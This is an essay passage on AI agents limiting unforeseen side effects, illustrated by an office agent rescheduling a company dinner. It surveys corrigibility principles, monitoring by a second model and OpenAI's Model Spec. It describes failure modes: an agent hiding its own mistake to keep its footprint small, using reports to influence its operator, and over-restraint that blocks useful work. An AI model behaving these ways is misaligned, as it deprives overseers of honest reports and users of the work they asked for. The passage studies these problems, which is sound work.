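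Whether someone can undo a change is a better-supported proxy than the number of systems. Suppose an unforeseen effect is equally likely to be good or bad, worth +1 or −1. A permanent change then has an expected value of zero. If people notice a bad effect with probability d and can undo it at no cost, the expected value is

½ · 1 − ½ · (1 − d) = d/2.

So reversible changes are preferable even if surprises are no worse than neutral on average, as long as somebody is likely to notice the bad ones. Counting systems also requires assuming that surprises are mostly bad. That is plausible for a company calendar, because guests arrange trains and childcare around it, and an unplanned change is more likely to disrupt those arrangements than improve them.

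Using proxies still requires some foresight. An agent with no information about the calendar's automatic notices will classify the edit as reversible, since it can always move the entry back.

An agent's self-restraint has its most distinctive role in preventing unforeseen side effects, because nobody can write specific rules against them. Operators can also enforce proxies for such effects, such as requiring approval for any message to more than five people. But often only the agent can see, halfway through a task, that the next step would be hard to undo.

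### Two lists from 2022

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, invited others to list the principles they would build into an AI meant to do one limited job without destroying the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a list in a few hours. He wanted the system to fail safely, so that its designers might get more than one attempt.

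One of Wentworth's main principles is locality. The system should avoid affecting, reasoning about or optimizing anything outside a limited region of space and time. The region should not contain the user, other people, other capable agents or the system's own hardware. He lists trades among the things to avoid.

By a strict standard of locality, moving a company dinner is a bad task for an agent. Nearly every useful step affects other people, and changing the booking is a trade with the restaurant. The agent could find a free date in a copy of the calendar and leave the rest to a person. Strict locality is therefore less a rule for office agents than a reason to give very capable systems a different kind of work.

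Other items on Wentworth's list suit an office agent better. One is that a plan should involve no more computation, observation or activity than the task needs. The dinner agent would read only the emails about this booking, which would also expose it to fewer planted instructions. Another is that the system should avoid giving work to other agents, and above all should not create new ones. If the dinner agent handed the booking to a sub-agent, the manager would have to check two agents' conduct, and the dinner agent might not have told the sub-agent that the budget is fixed.

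One of Wentworth's two warnings about any version of self-restraint is that the parts of locality conflict, because a system cannot avoid accidental effects on the outside without reasoning about the outside. To spare the client a confusing notice, the dinner agent has to consider who is on the invitation and what the calendar service will do. Wentworth advises choosing tasks in which the conflict doesn't arise, and otherwise having the system stop with an informative error, such as a message to the manager that an outside address is on the list. But an agent that isn't considering the outside may never discover a conflict to report.

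The other warning is that these are principles for designers, and some of them would be dangerous as goals for the running system. For example, one of his principles is that the system's behaviour should be predictable to a human. A designer can make the system more predictable by giving it fewer tools, but a system that pursued predictability as a goal might limit what its user could ask for. Training an agent to be restrained falls somewhere between these two cases, because the designer chooses the behaviour but cannot be sure what goal the agent has learned.

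Wentworth expected that a system following all his principles would probably do nothing directly useful at first, but that its error messages would help its designers understand the problem better. An operator who has bought an office agent is unlikely to accept one that does no useful work at first.

Yudkowsky presented his own list as the work of a fictional civilisation in a novel he was co-writing. Under "low impact", the system looks for a solution with few downstream effects beyond those that almost any reasonable way of doing the task would have. Moving the dinner always requires the guests to learn the new date, so telling them doesn't count against the dinner agent, but telling the client does.

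Yudkowsky also warned against reducing impact as far as possible. A system with that goal might try to freeze the whole universe in whatever state its formula scores as the lowest impact. Or it might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, because a survivor would go on to affect the world. Milder versions of the same problem have appeared in formal work on impact measures, in tests on small boards. His remedies include capping the penalty and having the system look for adequate solutions instead of the best ones. An agent that applied the same idea to its footprint would keep it small enough and not keep looking for ways to make it smaller.

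Another of Yudkowsky's principles is that every boundary should list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. The instructions in the case of the false police tip listed only what was forbidden, and that list did not include ordinary web forms. An agent could apply this principle to its own plan. Before starting, the dinner agent would list the calendar entry, the booking and the twenty guests as the only things it will affect, and would ask about anything else.

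His list also includes a partial way around the conflict Wentworth described. The planning component would consider only the near-term task. A separate component would answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the plan has effects a year from now, and could raise a warning. The planning component must never use the answers to improve its plans, because it might then find plans that avoid a warning without being safer. Someone could try this with current agents by having a second model review the dinner plan and send any warning to the manager, not to the first model.

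### Good tools and correctable agents

Both lists were attempts to describe corrigibility, or openness to correction. Some later writers have looked for one idea behind the separate principles. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes that a system is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool.

The argument starts with the gaps people leave in their plans. Someone decorating a flat may decide where the paintings go before working out how to hang them. This gap is useful because the person expects to fill it without changing the rest of the plan. A good tool fills many such gaps and disturbs little else. A screwdriver that sprayed flames from its handle could still turn screws well, but it would be unusable in a wooden house. People also need to see what a tool is doing and correct it as they go, so a drill should give some sign when the resistance suddenly increases.

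On this account, a tool has to avoid side effects across a wide range of plans it knows nothing about. This resembles the argument from unforeseen effects. The dinner agent doesn't know that the manager meant to use the old Thursday for interviews, or that one guest is resigning. It therefore can't judge how a stray message might affect those plans, but it can avoid sending one.

The account does not fully cover effects on outsiders. It treats something as a side effect because it may interfere with other parts of somebody's plan, and the client's train journey is not part of the manager's plan. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* leaves open how to describe the boundaries that different people would agree on. It also leaves the hardest work to the user, since a tool cannot take on a task that the user is confused about.

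A commenter on *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* prefers a definition in which the AI obeys commands and produces effects only through causal pathways that its operators have approved. Large side effects are then acceptable if the operators know about them. If the AI discovers a new pathway while working, it halts safely and asks. The dinner agent would have approval for notices to colleagues, and would stop when it found that one was going to an outside address. This handles the client's case better than counting systems, but again only if the agent predicts the notice. The commenter thinks the effects beyond a small predictable set are essentially noise. That seems too optimistic for an office agent, because a colleague who knows the client may easily foresee an effect that looks like noise to the agent.

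Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, starts from correction instead. His corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving the people it works for the power to fix its flaws and mistakes. He illustrates this with stories about a household agent called Cora and its owner, Prince. Cora returns a dictionary to the shelf because leaving it out might have downsides that Cora has not thought of. When told to do the laundry while Prince is away, Cora washes the clothes in the usual way rather than use a cheaper scheme involving an outside laundry service, because complicated plans are more likely to have consequences that Prince did not foresee. Familiarity is another proxy for how likely a plan is to have unforeseen effects, and perhaps a more practical one than the number of systems. An agent guided by familiarity would book dinner through the restaurant's own form even if a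 new concierge service promised a better table.

Harms's account and the tool account disagree about actions that nobody asked for. In Harms's examples, Cora puts out a candle burning in an empty room, because Prince can relight it but cannot recover the burned wax. Cora also removes a rusty nail from a wall, keeps it somewhere safe and tells Prince. A tool such as a screwdriver would do neither. These side effects are probably good, and they follow from the aim of keeping Prince able to correct things. An agent on Harms's model may therefore affect the world more than one that does only its task. OpenAI's 2025 text would have forbidden an office agent from doing the equivalent, since it required approval for any out-of-scope action, even one in the user's interest.

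Harms intends the stories to show what people should want from a corrigible agent, not how to train one. They don't establish that any training method would produce Cora's caution without also making the agent intervene too often over hazards such as lit candles.

### When restraint backfires

Confining an agent's work to a small region doesn't confine its effects. Researchers have discussed an AI that builds molecular machines inside a one-metre cube and ignores everything beyond it. At the very least, it might release waste heat on the scale of a nuclear explosion. An office agent that considered only the calendar would also have effects outside it, though smaller ones, through notices it hadn't considered.

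Defenders of such limits reply that these leaks are not aimed at anyone. An AI that never thinks about people has not designed its waste to escape their monitoring, so people can look for the waste, seal the site or choose a remote one. Defenders also expect such an AI to be easier to shut down. Their reply depends on the system not being vastly more capable than its designers. Even then, it is more persuasive about overreach than about accidents, because the client gets the same confusing notice whether or not the agent was thinking about clients.

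Restraint can also prevent an agent from looking things up or asking. Suppose the calendar has two dinners with similar names, and the agent would guess wrong one time in ten about which to move. Moving the wrong dinner would waste fifteen minutes for each of twenty people, or five hours in total, so guessing wastes half an hour on average. Asking the manager takes about a minute. This worry is realistic, since Li and colleagues partly blamed unwanted changes in their experiment on agents that acted without checking first. Wentworth objects only to more observation than the task needs, which leaves room for such checks, but an agent may not know what it needs to see until it has looked.

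OpenAI warned in 2025 that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. In Harms's stories, Prince complains about hearing of every candle and nail. Prince and Cora then agree on what Cora should report at once, what can wait for a convenient moment, and what belongs only in a written journal. An office could, for instance, decide in advance that the agent should ask about outside addresses but not about the colour of the calendar entry.

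Doing nothing can also be harmful, most obviously when the agent has cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one. In 2025, OpenAI told the model to prepare for a failed plan or a sudden shutdown before taking irreversible steps, for example by saving a backup or doing a trial run. The dinner agent could make the new booking before cancelling the old one. Its footprint would be larger while it held two tables, but an interruption would leave the company with an extra table rather than nowhere to eat. An agent should probably be more reluctant to start a risky task than to finish one it has already begun.

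Avoiding one channel may shift work to another. If the dinner agent avoids the restaurant's booking form, it has to write an email, and a member of staff spends time on a change that the form would have made automatically. If it avoids email too, the manager has to telephone. Each time, the agent uses fewer interfaces but other people do more work, so a count of its interfaces should also include what it causes people to do. Handing work to people is sometimes right, though. Yudkowsky wanted human operators to take over important or dangerous steps, provided this didn't slow the system so much that it became useless. Paying a large deposit might qualify, but checking the opening hours would not.

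An agent that tries to keep its footprint small can hide what it has done. Suppose it changes a manager's calendar event to the wrong date. The correction with the smallest footprint is to change the date back with notifications turned off, but guests who have already seen the wrong date will still act on it. If the agent counts every message as part of its footprint, it also has a reason not to tell the manager about the mistake.

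The obvious remedy is to exempt reports to the manager and corrections to the people affected from the limits. Wentworth wanted failures to be as noticeable and informative as possible. He also warned designers about their own incentives. If they keep discarding versions that report errors, they may end up with one whose errors are harder to see. A developer who penalizes an agent for each message during training runs this risk.

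Reports can also do some harm, because an agent can use them to influence the person who reads them. The commenter on *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* would restrict the agent to approved ways of communicating with its operators, but then the agent needs an approved way to ask for approval. The commenter's only solution is to set a few communication pathways in advance. For an office agent, a reasonable pathway would be a log that ordinary software writes automatically, because the agent doesn't choose what goes into it.

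### What developers and researchers ask for

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* appears to draw on more than one of these arguments. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes "accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions". This is the argument from expected harm, since the model is supposed to weigh the consequences it can predict. Infobae reports that the revision also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, and explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. These additions fit the argument that people should be able to check what an agent does.

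OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* acknowledges that models will meet situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and it relies on good judgment and faithfulness to human intent and oversight in those cases. The 2025 version was more specific about unforeseen consequences. It told the model to "minimize the chance of bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm that the user might not have agreed to, and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users and non-users. thezvi considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the change of emphasis may be smaller than the wording implies.

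Making the control of side effects a user-level principle may matter more. Under OpenAI's 2025 levels of authority, users and developers can explicitly override user-level defaults. The dinner agent's manager could tell it not to worry about a few extra notices. This is sensible when the manager bears the consequences, since the manager is best placed to decide whether speed is worth the risk. It is harder to justify when the harm falls on the client, who never gave the instruction, although other rules in the document may still protect outsiders.

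The 2025 version also described a way to make an agreement with the agent enforceable. The platform could check a structured record of the permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost, and the agent would have to stop when a timer ran out unless someone confirmed a new scope. If the record allowed the dinner agent to spend at most 200 euros by Friday, the payment system could refuse a charge of 300 whatever the agent had decided, so the operator's limit would no longer depend on the agent's restraint. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the general aim as having the model fill in missing details autonomously "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

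CNA compares OpenAI's revision with Anthropic's constitution, a written set of principles meant to guide its models' behaviour. Anthropic advises outside testers to forbid internet access in the prompt. This also depends on the model's disposition to follow instructions, since the prompt doesn't block an open connection.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts more of the burden on people. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and universities, used it to set priorities for safety research. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, starting with least privilege. Another priority is confining agents to sandboxes to contain their mistakes. Least privilege and sandboxing rely on the argument from expected harm, while auditability, traceable identity, legibility and human oversight rely on the argument about checking.

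The contributors divide responsibility for these principles among developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. They regard some principles as well established but consider systems of several agents a continuing research problem. An operator cannot take tools away from someone else's agent. When the dinner agent negotiates with the restaurant's booking agent, the manager depends partly on how the restaurant has limited its agent and partly on what that agent does within those limits.
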